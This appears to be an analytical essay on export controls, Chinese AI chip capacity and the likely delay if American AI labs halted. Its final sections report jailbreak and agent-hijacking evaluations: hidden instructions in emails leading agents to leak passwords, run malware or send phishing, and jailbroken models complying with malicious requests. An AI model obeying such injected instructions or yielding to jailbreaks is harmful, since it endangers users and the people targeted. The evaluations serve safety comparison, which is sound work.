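- December 2024: New controls cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.
- April 2025: The Trump administration bans the H20.
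- May 2025: It announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: It allows the H20 again. Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* describes American officials defending this on the grounds that the H20 was a downgraded chip and that selling it would hold Huawei back.
- December 2025: It decides to allow sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Amodei called the decision "crazy", Wccftech reported.
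- November 2026: It restricts remote access to American chips.

The last change addresses remote access. The earlier rules mostly concerned where chips went, so a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in, say, Malaysia and use them over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Existing providers have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

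"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with the same processing power, so it couldn't repeat that run in a rented data centre unless the owner got a licence.

### What a chip shortage does to a lab

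Allen estimated that hundreds of experiments preceded V3's final training run. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing a lab needs to develop a model. A lab short of chips can still concentrate them on one big run, but it has to test fewer ideas beforehand and make more design choices by guesswork.

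There is a simple model of how much this matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose two labs have equally good researchers, but one has a tenth of the other's compute for experiments. It would progress at 0.1^0.45 ≈ 35% of the other's rate. To make up for this with people alone, it would need 10^(0.45 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 6.6 times as much research labour. The exponents are uncertain, and the formula describes finding new ideas, whereas a follower can read some of the leader's ideas in papers. This is probably one reason Chinese labs have kept closer than the formula would predict.

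A chip shortage mostly makes the final training run slower. Cunningham estimates that pretraining a model of Kimi K3's size would take 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, or from 33 to 146 days depending on breakdowns and efficiency. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could theoretically do it in about five days. But labs may not have enough money or chips to train the largest models at all. In the leaked minutes, Liang said that the biggest models had about 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on computing.

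Labs must divide their chips between serving customers and research. When DeepSeek released V4, it acknowledged that chip supply would limit the service until Huawei made more, and it expected to cut V4 Pro's price significantly then, according to Capacity, a telecoms trade publication. High prices turn away users, whose payments could fund more chips. Serving capacity also affects training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate attempts at tasks, which is much the same work as answering users.

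### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

DeepSeek tried to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips, according to an Epoch AI report on Huawei's plans. The Ascend chips' software was probably a large part of the problem. Programmers have used Nvidia's software for years, while Epoch AI describes the Chinese alternatives as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

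Huawei's part in V4 is less clear. DeepSeek said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training, but neither company specified which stage. Cunningham concludes that the 16,000 Huawei chips Liang reportedly described could serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its later training, but that nothing establishes that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on them. A separate group that includes Huawei did run later-stage training on V4 Pro, a smaller job than pretraining, using at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

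Huawei's chips are better suited to running models for users than to training them. To write each word, a model has to read its parameters and its record of the conversation from memory, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. Training needs far more arithmetic, and thousands of chips have to exchange updates continuously. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips when serving users, but eight to ten when training a frontier model.

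TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to answer users, and has no current plans to train on them. DeepSeek still relies on Nvidia for training, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model in the V4 family.

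The best evidence that a Chinese lab can pretrain a large model without Nvidia comes from the food-delivery company Meituan. It says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses about 48 billion parameters at a time and trained on at least 35 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

or three times as much as V3. Cunningham found Meituan's account technically plausible and estimated that the run would have taken about 33 days. LongCat is well below the frontier, at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but the trouble with R2 no longer supports the idea that large training runs on Chinese chips are impossible.

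Quantity is the bigger obstacle. Analysts often convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, worth 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or roughly 25 times less, as Somala and Bye (2026) put it in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

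Many of Huawei's chips have also depended on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the December 2024 export controls, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The newer Ascend 950 relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which can't make transistors as small as TSMC's because export controls keep the necessary machines out of China. The 950's processors are smaller than the 910C's, probably because SMIC would have had to throw away too many large ones. The 950 has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping four years earlier.

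Epoch AI forecasts that if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028, or 3% if measured by memory speed, which matters more for serving models. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China supplied would raise the 1% figure to 11%. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Other Chinese companies make AI chips too, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

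Satellite images support the general picture. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted its cooling units to estimate its buildings' power capacity, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the campus had the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

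Cottier and Bye also report that Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by March 2026. At 0.76 H100s each, these equal roughly 690,000 H100s, or about 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2 alone.

### Does compute decide who leads?

In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have that many chips. He argued that China would have them only if the export controls failed, because smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not easily ten or a hundred billion. He thought DeepSeek's success didn't change this, because the company had tens of thousands of chips and the controls were never meant to stop China from getting that many.

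He was right that the gap in chips would grow well beyond the factor of two or three he had guessed. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, more than 50 times what Liang supposedly told investors DeepSeek had. The gap between the models has not grown as much, at least on public tests.

Efficiency is the obvious explanation. Epoch AI's sixfold yearly fall in the compute that a given capability needs may even be too low for a lab that is catching up to an existing model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from an AI safety organisation in California, looks only at the cheapest model to reach each level and gets 16 to 60 times a year. If a follower has access to these improvements, the time until it can match a leader's model is

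months = 12 × ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Follower has 1/20 of the compute | Follower has 1/4 of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | 20 months | 9 months |
| 16× | 13 months | 6 months |
| 60× | 9 months | 4 months |

The first column uses Liang's reported claim that DeepSeek gets comparable results with a twentieth of American labs' computing power. In the same meeting minutes, he put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind, which is consistent with that claim. But he was raising money to buy computing power, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage. Most outside estimates of the lag are also shorter.

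The second column is probably closer to the truth for individual training runs. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. Cunningham's estimate for pretraining Kimi K3 is 2.4 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of that limit. Moonshot hasn't disclosed its training data, so Cunningham used LongCat's figure. Observed lags of three to eight months also fit the second column fairly well.

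Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. This is a notable thing for Anthropic to publish, because it makes the case for chip controls, which the company supports, look weaker. A commenter quoted in backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, replied that the strongest Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Even so, that amount is now within reach of Chinese hardware. If the chips at Horinger worked together at 30% of their theoretical speed, and an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would need

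10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 4.1 million seconds

or about 48 days. Colossus 2 would need between three and four.

So a shortage of chips doesn't keep Chinese labs from training a model as large as most of Anthropic's. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. I think the two statements are compatible, because algorithmic progress comes largely from experiments, which need chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this link in its forecasts, so a slowdown in compute investment also slows algorithmic progress.

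Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic supports the same conclusion. METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have expanded its compute for experiments to keep up with its more productive researchers, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half.

Efficiency can therefore make up for a lack of chips quite well when a lab is catching up, because other labs have already run many of the failed experiments. It helps less at the frontier. The leader can use the same efficient methods on far more chips, and as Amodei pointed out, companies tend to use such savings to train better models rather than to get by with fewer chips. A Chinese lab with no one ahead of it would have to run more of the experiments itself, and its chip shortage is worst for that work.

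Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 chips of Huawei's Ascend 950 class, available for much of a year, could support the whole development of a model like K3. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough for three to six such projects if nobody used the chips for anything else. But DeepSeek's planned data centre alone would use half of that supply to serve customers.

### Chips if an American lab closed

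If Anthropic closed tomorrow, Chinese labs would immediately lose Claude as a source of training data and a coding tool, but they would have just as many chips. Nvidia would still design them, TSMC would still make them, and the US government would still decide who could buy them. Other American companies would probably take over Anthropic's share of the world's chips, and the new rule on remote access would make it hard for Chinese labs to rent much of it. The export controls might weaken a little over time without Anthropic lobbying for them, but they began before the company released its first model.

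A halt by all American labs would leave the export controls in place too, at least at first. But chipmakers would lose their largest customers for AI training and have a strong reason to press Washington for permission to sell to China. Washington's decision could matter more than anything Huawei does. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029.

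## How much later would advanced AI arrive if one American lab stopped, or all of them?

If one American lab stopped building, advanced AI would probably arrive a few months later at most. If all American labs stopped, the progress they would have made over the next two years might come one to four years late. Both estimates are rough, and the second depends mainly on how fast Chinese labs would advance with nobody ahead of them, which nobody has been able to observe.

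Estimates usually put Chinese labs three to eight months behind American labs, but they can't settle the question because they come from a period when the American labs kept working.

### A simple formula for the delay

A small calculation shows how far lag and delay can differ. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose American labs would reach some target in G months if they carried on, but all of them stop today. The best Chinese lab is L months behind. It needs L months at its usual speed to reach today's American level, because up to that point it is following a route that others have already taken. After that it has to find its own way and advances at a fraction r of its old speed, so progress that would have taken the Americans G months takes G ÷ r months. The target arrives after L + G/r months instead of G, which means that

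delay = L + G(1/r − 1)

If a lab is 7 months behind, the target is 24 months away for the Americans and r is 0.8, the lab reaches today's American level in month 7. It then needs another 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 months, so it reaches the target in month 37. The Americans would have reached it in month 24, so the delay is 13 months. In the table, the lag stays at 7 months and the other two numbers vary.

| Chinese labs' speed without leaders (r) | Delay if the target was 12 months away | 24 months away | 60 months away |
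|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no slower) | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 0.8 | 10 months | 13 months | 22 months |
| 0.5 | 19 months | 31 months | 67 months |
| 0.35 | 29 months | 52 months | 118 months |

If China is seven months behind, a halt by all American labs would delay advanced AI by seven months only if Chinese labs kept up the same pace on their own. If they went half as fast, a target that had been two years away would be delayed by more than four times as long.

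DeepSeek's releases mainly changed people's estimates of L, China's lag. Someone who thought China was 18 months behind in 2024 and seven months behind after R1 should have cut the expected delay by 11 months. If Chinese labs need no help, the delay for a two-year target falls from 18 months to 7, and a halt starts to look pointless. If they would slow to half speed, the delay falls from 42 months to 31, which is still long. The present disagreement about the lag matters even less. Raising the estimate from three months to eight adds five months to the delay, whereas lowering r from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 18.

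### What the formula leaves out

The biggest simplification is holding r constant. During a halt, Chinese chipmakers would keep expanding, Washington might relax the export controls, and some researchers and investors would move to whichever labs were still building. Suppose Chinese labs fall to half speed when they reach today's American level, then recover steadily to full speed over two years. They make 18 months of progress in those two years and need six more months to finish. The delay is then 13 months instead of 31.

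Progress also comes in jumps, and an average speed leaves out the wait for a single discovery. If the next two years of progress depend on one new idea that Chinese labs find a year later than American labs would have, and everything else continues at the old pace, the delay is 7 + 12 = 19 months. If Chinese labs find the idea as soon as American labs would have, the delay is only seven months.

In the formula, Chinese labs also cover the first L months at their old speed. This is reasonable if American labs stop training new models but keep selling existing ones, because Chinese labs could keep collecting outputs from Claude and GPT. If the American companies switched everything off, catching up would be slower too. At half speed from the first day, the seven months would become 14, and the delay for a two-year target would be 38 months. L should also be somewhat larger than the published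 lags if American labs have finished, unreleased models.

One proposal in online debates is a temporary halt, in which Anthropic would stop improving its models for three months, put all its resources into safety, and ask the other labs to join. If all the leading labs did this and then resumed, the delay would be three months at most, and probably less, since they could keep building data centres and planning the next training run. Meanwhile the followers would catch up, which would cut a seven-month lead to four months and eliminate the lead of about three months that public tests showed in December 2026.

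### If one lab stops

If one American lab stops, L is the time its nearest American rival needs to catch up. In late 2025 GPT-5.2 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 within a month, so L is about one month if the leader stops and zero if any other lab does. Chinese labs are further behind, so DeepSeek's releases changed little in this case.

The fraction r should be close to 1, because the remaining labs could still learn from one another. A rough upper limit on the loss comes from a hypothetical case in which five equal labs share everything they learn. If one vanished with all its staff and chips, the others would have four-fifths of the original labour and compute. The exponents on labour and compute add up to 1 in Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress, so the group would go at 80% of its old speed. A two-year target would come 1 + 6 = 7 months late.

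In practice, labs keep secrets and repeat much of each other's work, so losing one of five labs would slow progress by less than a fifth. Other labs could also take on its staff and chips. Suppose rivals took over all the chips and hired half the staff, while the other half left the field. The field would lose a tenth of its labour and none of its compute. Progress would continue at 0.9^0.55 ≈ 94% of the old speed, and the delay would be about 2.4 months.

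How many people left the field would depend on why the lab had stopped. If it ran out of money, nearly all of its engineers would look for similar jobs. If it stopped because of alarming results in its own tests, some engineers would have seen those results and might not want to build the same thing for OpenAI.

A few people may account for much of the progress in AI. One participant in the online debates argued that small teams pursuing ideas that were unpopular at the time did much of the work behind the big breakthroughs, and gave the example of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. If Radford had retired, the participant thought, others might have taken much longer than a month to have the same idea. That may well be true, but a lab's closure would delay such discoveries only if the people who would have made them also stopped working, or lost the freedom and the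 chips they need.

### How much does Anthropic speed things up?

Most of the argument about single labs has been about Anthropic, because it warns the most about the dangers. One critic, who wants the company to stop racing, still thinks it shortens the time to advanced AI only a little, because it doesn't leak many research ideas. For instance, it seems to have revealed little about reasoning models until OpenAI and DeepSeek had made the approach public. Its main effect comes through competition. Only two or three companies really compete with OpenAI at the frontier, so Anthropic's presence gives OpenAI a reason to release its models sooner and check them less.

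The same critic thinks Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably brought advanced AI a good deal closer. Stopping Anthropic today could still have only a small effect, because OpenAI, Google and others are now committed to the race and would stay in it.

Another participant guessed that Anthropic's effect was three to five months, mainly because OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic as a competitor. Someone replied that it was a big leap from a product coming out some months early to transformative AI arriving early by the same amount. The reply seems right, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 more than seven months before releasing it, and competition could shorten that wait without making the training any faster. An early release does have some effect on later progress, because it brings in revenue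 and shows other companies what is possible, as ChatGPT did on a large scale. But there is no reason to expect transformative AI to arrive early by the same number of months as the product.

Defenders of Anthropic often argue that it is just a middleman between investors who want to pay for AI research and researchers who want to be paid to do it. They say that if it disappeared, the same money would reach the same people through OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. On this view, a lab can decide how much of the money passes through it and direct some to safety, but it can't reduce the total.

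The middleman argument is mostly right for a lab that closes quietly. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and both could spend the money on their own models instead. But the argument relies on investors staying as enthusiastic as they are now, and their enthusiasm depends partly on what the labs do and say. If the company with the best model announced that it couldn't make the next one safe, some investors would wonder whether governments were about to restrict the whole industry. Others would see a chance to take its customers. It is hard to guess which group would be larger. The argument also doesn't apply to chips and experienced researchers, which are harder to find than money.

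### How rivals might react

A lab's exit could make its rivals faster or slower. They would gain customers and have more revenue to spend on chips. They would also have one fewer competitor, so they could take longer over each release. Even a lab that cared nothing about catastrophe would probably use some of that time, because software companies have ordinary reasons to delay a release, such as bugs and security holes.

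The larger disagreement is about the signal an exit would send. Supporters of a pause by Anthropic alone think it would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose chief executives have both suggested that they would stop if others did. They cite the response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first considered too powerful for public release. Anthropic gave selected institutions early access so that they could find security flaws. This programme, Project Glasswing, eventually covered institutions in about 15 countries, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Governments took notice, and the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, for example, called for a German AI safety institute.

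Opponents reply that a lab can only do this once, because after a pause it would lose market share, and with it the influence it might later have used to bring about an agreement. They also doubt that Mythos is a good precedent. Anthropic held that model back for its skill at hacking, a specific reason that outsiders could understand and partly check. A pause because of a general worry about losing control of AI would look much less convincing. One commenter argued that the pause has failed if journalists ask why the company paused, because the company should already have published evidence that frightened other experts as well.

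That last point seems the most useful, and both sides could accept it. Whether rivals slow down probably depends less on a lab's decision to stop than on the evidence of danger it can show them. A lab with strong evidence could publish it without stopping, though people might then ask why it was still building AI.

### The three weeks without Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the world briefly lost access to a leading lab's best models, although the lab had not chosen to withdraw them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, on 9 June. Three days later the US government issued an order under its export-control powers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, whether they were abroad or in the United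 States.

Anthropic could have tried to screen its users by nationality, but it disabled both models for everyone (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*). Its other models stayed available. The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

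The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security problems, report malicious use to the government, and help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Chinese companies moved quickly to benefit. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 the day after Fable went offline. Shen reported that its founder, Tang Jie, called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and stressed that his model was fully open. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% in Hong Kong on the Monday after the order. MiniMax also presented its latest release as a kind of response to Washington.

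Customers talked about switching, but there is little evidence of how many did. *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* (李, 2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, quoted Yash Patel, the chief executive of Applied Compute. Patel said he had heard more from businesses about wanting their own models in the past month than in all of the previous year, and that some were looking again at Chinese models they had recently avoided. Fable had been unavailable for only a few days, so part of this interest came before the order. Patel also mentioned rising prices as a cause.

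The popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, is no better evidence of switching. Gordon reported on 16 June that the four most-used models there came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi, but his figures were for the previous week, and Fable went offline only on the Friday evening of that week. The Chinese models were already popular, mainly because they are cheap.

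People have used the episode to argue that Chinese labs would simply replace an American lab that stopped. It is weak evidence for that:

- The order restricted access to two finished models. It did not tell Anthropic to stop developing new ones, though its foreign employees presumably had to do some of their work with older models.
- It lasted less than three weeks, which is shorter than nearly every estimate of the Chinese lag. Even if Anthropic had stopped all its research, nobody could have seen the effect on progress in that time.
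- Anthropic said from the start that it was trying to restore access. A company that expects Fable back soon has little reason to rebuild its software around another model.
- Z.ai had obviously developed GLM-5.2 before the order. It could time the announcement to suit the news, but the order didn't help it build the model. The rise in its share price may also have been partly a response to the new model itself.

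Customers' reactions are more informative, but they fit a halt by all American labs better than a halt by one. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Fortune that no government had before ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. A customer in Japan or Brazil who switched from Claude to GPT would have faced the same risk, because Washington could have given OpenAI a similar order. An open-weight model running on the customer's own computers avoided that risk. If Anthropic had closed voluntarily, its customers would not have had that reason to avoid OpenAI and Google, and most would probably have gone to one of them.

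### If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stop

The highest estimate in the online debates is a delay of five to ten years, which one commenter found plausible if only the three leading labs stopped. In the commenter's view, almost everyone else is pretending to compete, following the three leaders (as DeepSeek and other Chinese labs do), or pursuing a dead end. The commenter's main evidence was o1. Many people had been experimenting with reinforcement learning for reasoning, but they put serious resources into it only after OpenAI had shown an impressive result.

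The formula can test this. After such a halt the replacements would be Meta, Amazon, Musk's SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and the Chinese labs. The gap is uncertain, but Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the best closed model in December 2026, so 6 is a reasonable value for L. For a two-year target, a delay of five years then requires

60 = 6 + 24(1/r − 1), so r ≈ 0.31

and a delay of ten years requires an r of about 0.17. In other words, the rest of the world would have to go at between a sixth and a third of the present speed.

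This seems too slow. SpaceX already owns the world's largest AI data centre, and unless a law covered the whole industry, other American companies could take on the three closed labs' huge number of chips and thousands of experienced engineers. The example of o1 doesn't support such a low number either. Without it, Chinese labs would probably have built a reasoning model some months later, not years. If the next two years included one discovery of that kind and it came nine months late, the total delay would be 6 + 9 = 15 months. For the total to reach five years, the delays to discoveries would have to add up to four and a half years.

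The commenter's range of five to ten years is easier to defend if advanced AI is further away. If the three labs needed five years to reach it, a replacement going at 53% of the old speed would be five years late, and one going at 34% would be ten years late. But the commenter expected the extra time to matter most if advanced AI was only a year or two away, when a delay of five to ten years is least plausible.

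It would be more plausible if the reason for the halt also changed other people's minds. If the three labs stopped because they had found strong evidence of danger, their engineers might refuse to join SpaceX, and Congress might not let SpaceX carry on. Much of the delay would then come from the evidence and the law.

### If every American lab stops

People who oppose a halt by all American labs often assume that Chinese labs would carry on much as before. SiliconANGLE reported the argument that, without strict compliance checks, countries such as China could ignore a pause and take the lead. The analyst Rob Enderle added that data centres and research on algorithms are much harder to track than nuclear facilities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic gave a similar reason for wanting global coordination in June 2026, warning that a slowdown without it could let the "least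 cautious" developers catch up.

These claims about who would lead are hard to dispute. In the formula, a Chinese lab that is seven months behind passes the Americans after seven months, whatever r is, because it covers that distance at its old speed. But the technology could still arrive much later. With an r of 0.35, Chinese labs would lead for more than five years before reaching a target that American labs would have reached in two. Someone who cares mainly about who leads and someone who wants more time to make AI safe could therefore agree on all the numbers and still disagree about the halt.

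Chinese labs have almost never led in AI, so their record doesn't show how fast they would advance if they did. In the discussion of *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, one writer noted that V3 and R1 were impressive but "didn't advance the absolute capabilities frontier", though they may have lowered the cost of reaching it. Others reply that a lab can be original without having the best model. DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts was new in several ways, and Meta appears to have copied parts of it for Llama 4.

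The chip shortage alone could account for a low r. Greenblatt's formula gives a speed of 35% for a lab with a tenth of the compute. At that speed, a two-year target would arrive a little over four years late. With a quarter of the compute, the speed would be about 54% and the delay a little over two years.

These speeds are for one lab working alone, but Chinese labs publish so much that they partly work together. Two labs, each with a tenth of the compute, would go twice as fast as one if they shared all their results and never repeated each other's work. That would be about 71% of the American speed, and the delay would fall to about 17 months. Complete sharing is unlikely, especially once the labs were competing for first place in the world instead of third or fourth. But there are more than two Chinese labs, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba already release their models' parameters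 and often describe their methods.

Chinese labs would also gain some of the Americans' foreign customers, who would have few other places to go, and Chinese researchers working in California might return home. The extra revenue would help these labs less than permission to buy American chips. If Washington stopped American labs from building but allowed sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, it would raise r and undo much of the delay it was trying to create.

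The growing use of AI in research works in the opposite direction. Greenblatt's formula treats labour and compute as separate, but AI systems that do research need chips to run. If AI did all the research, a lab with a quarter of the compute could run only a quarter as many such systems, and its speed would fall from 54% to 25%. The delay for a two-year target would rise to 79 months. This is an extreme case, because people still do part of the work, but a shortage of chips should slow a lab more as AI takes over more of the research.

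These considerations suggest an r of perhaps 0.35 to 0.8, and a delay of 13 to 52 months for a two-year target. A figure below 0.35 would require Chinese labs to be both short of chips and unable to build on each other's work, though they have done so since V3. A figure close to 1 would mean that they gain almost nothing from having someone ahead of them, which would make it hard to explain why Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek went to so much trouble to get access to Claude.

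### Why the separate delays don't add up

Fortune (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued. As a claim about timing, this is close to correct. In the example with five equal labs, one lab's exit delayed a two-year target by about 2.4 months.

Each of the five labs could correctly argue that stopping alone would delay advanced AI by only 2.4 months. Those five delays add up to 12 months, but if all five labs stopped at once, and Chinese labs went at half speed without them, the delay would be 31 months. The combined delay is longer because each lab's effect is small only when the other four are there to replace it.

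So the value of one lab's exit depends heavily on whether others would follow. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one lab's exit leads to a halt by all American labs, and a 90% chance that nothing else changes. The expected delay is

0.9 × 2.4 + 0.1 × 31 ≈ 5.3 months

or more than twice the delay from the exit alone. This is why some of the people who accept that one lab matters little by itself still want any of the leading labs to stop.

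Those who want Anthropic to stay in the race can use the same arithmetic. If staying kept it influential enough to have a 10% chance of bringing about a general halt later, the expected delay would be 0.1 × 31 = 3.1 months. Staying would then be better than leaving only if leaving reduced the chance of a general halt to below about 2.5%. These probabilities are invented, and a later halt might gain less time. Still, anyone who defends staying for the sake of a later agreement has to believe that a lab that has stopped would have much less influence over the others than one that is still competing with them.

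## Would the labs that took over be less careful?

Chinese labs would probably be less careful than the leading American ones, at least about preventing misuse. But if only one American lab stopped, other American companies would mostly take its place, and some of them do little better than the Chinese labs.

A lab's exit can change the risk of a catastrophe even if it causes no delay. Suppose the lab is about to build a system with a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival would finish an equally capable one on the same day. The lab's exit adds six percentage points of risk if the rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one point if that chance is 5%. Nobody can measure such risks, so people compare how models behave in tests and what precautions the labs take.

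### How DeepSeek's models did in outside tests

Anthropic tests whether models will give out information about biological weapons that isn't on Google or easy to find in textbooks. In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving it out and had done worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested. He gave no scores and didn't name the other models. He didn't think models were dangerous in this way yet, but he thought they might be within a year or two.

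*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an academic comparison, found that R1 gave about ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini. R1's unsafe answers were also more detailed.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, which found DeepSeek's models behind on capability, also compared their safeguards with those of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, R1's May update complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models complied with 8%. The May update was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested.

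CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's password to a stranger. Agents running on the May update were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the hidden instructions. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

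### What DeepSeek found in its own tests

DeepSeek's own results support the same conclusion as CAISI's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the Nature paper, includes a safety report. DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 subjects, such as terrorism, privacy and discrimination, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It then combined questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232 and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

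DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter it uses on its own service. The filter checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a list of safety rules, and the service can withdraw the answer if V3 finds a violation. The American models' results reflect any filters their makers use.

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions (%) | Unsafe answers, with jailbreak (%) | Refusals, with jailbreak (%) |
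|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 without filter | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* calls R1's inherent safety "moderate" and comparable with GPT-4o's. That is fair for plain questions, but with a jailbreak, R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. R1 also did much worse than V3, which DeepSeek built on the same pretrained model, so something in R1's later training probably made it easier to jailbreak.

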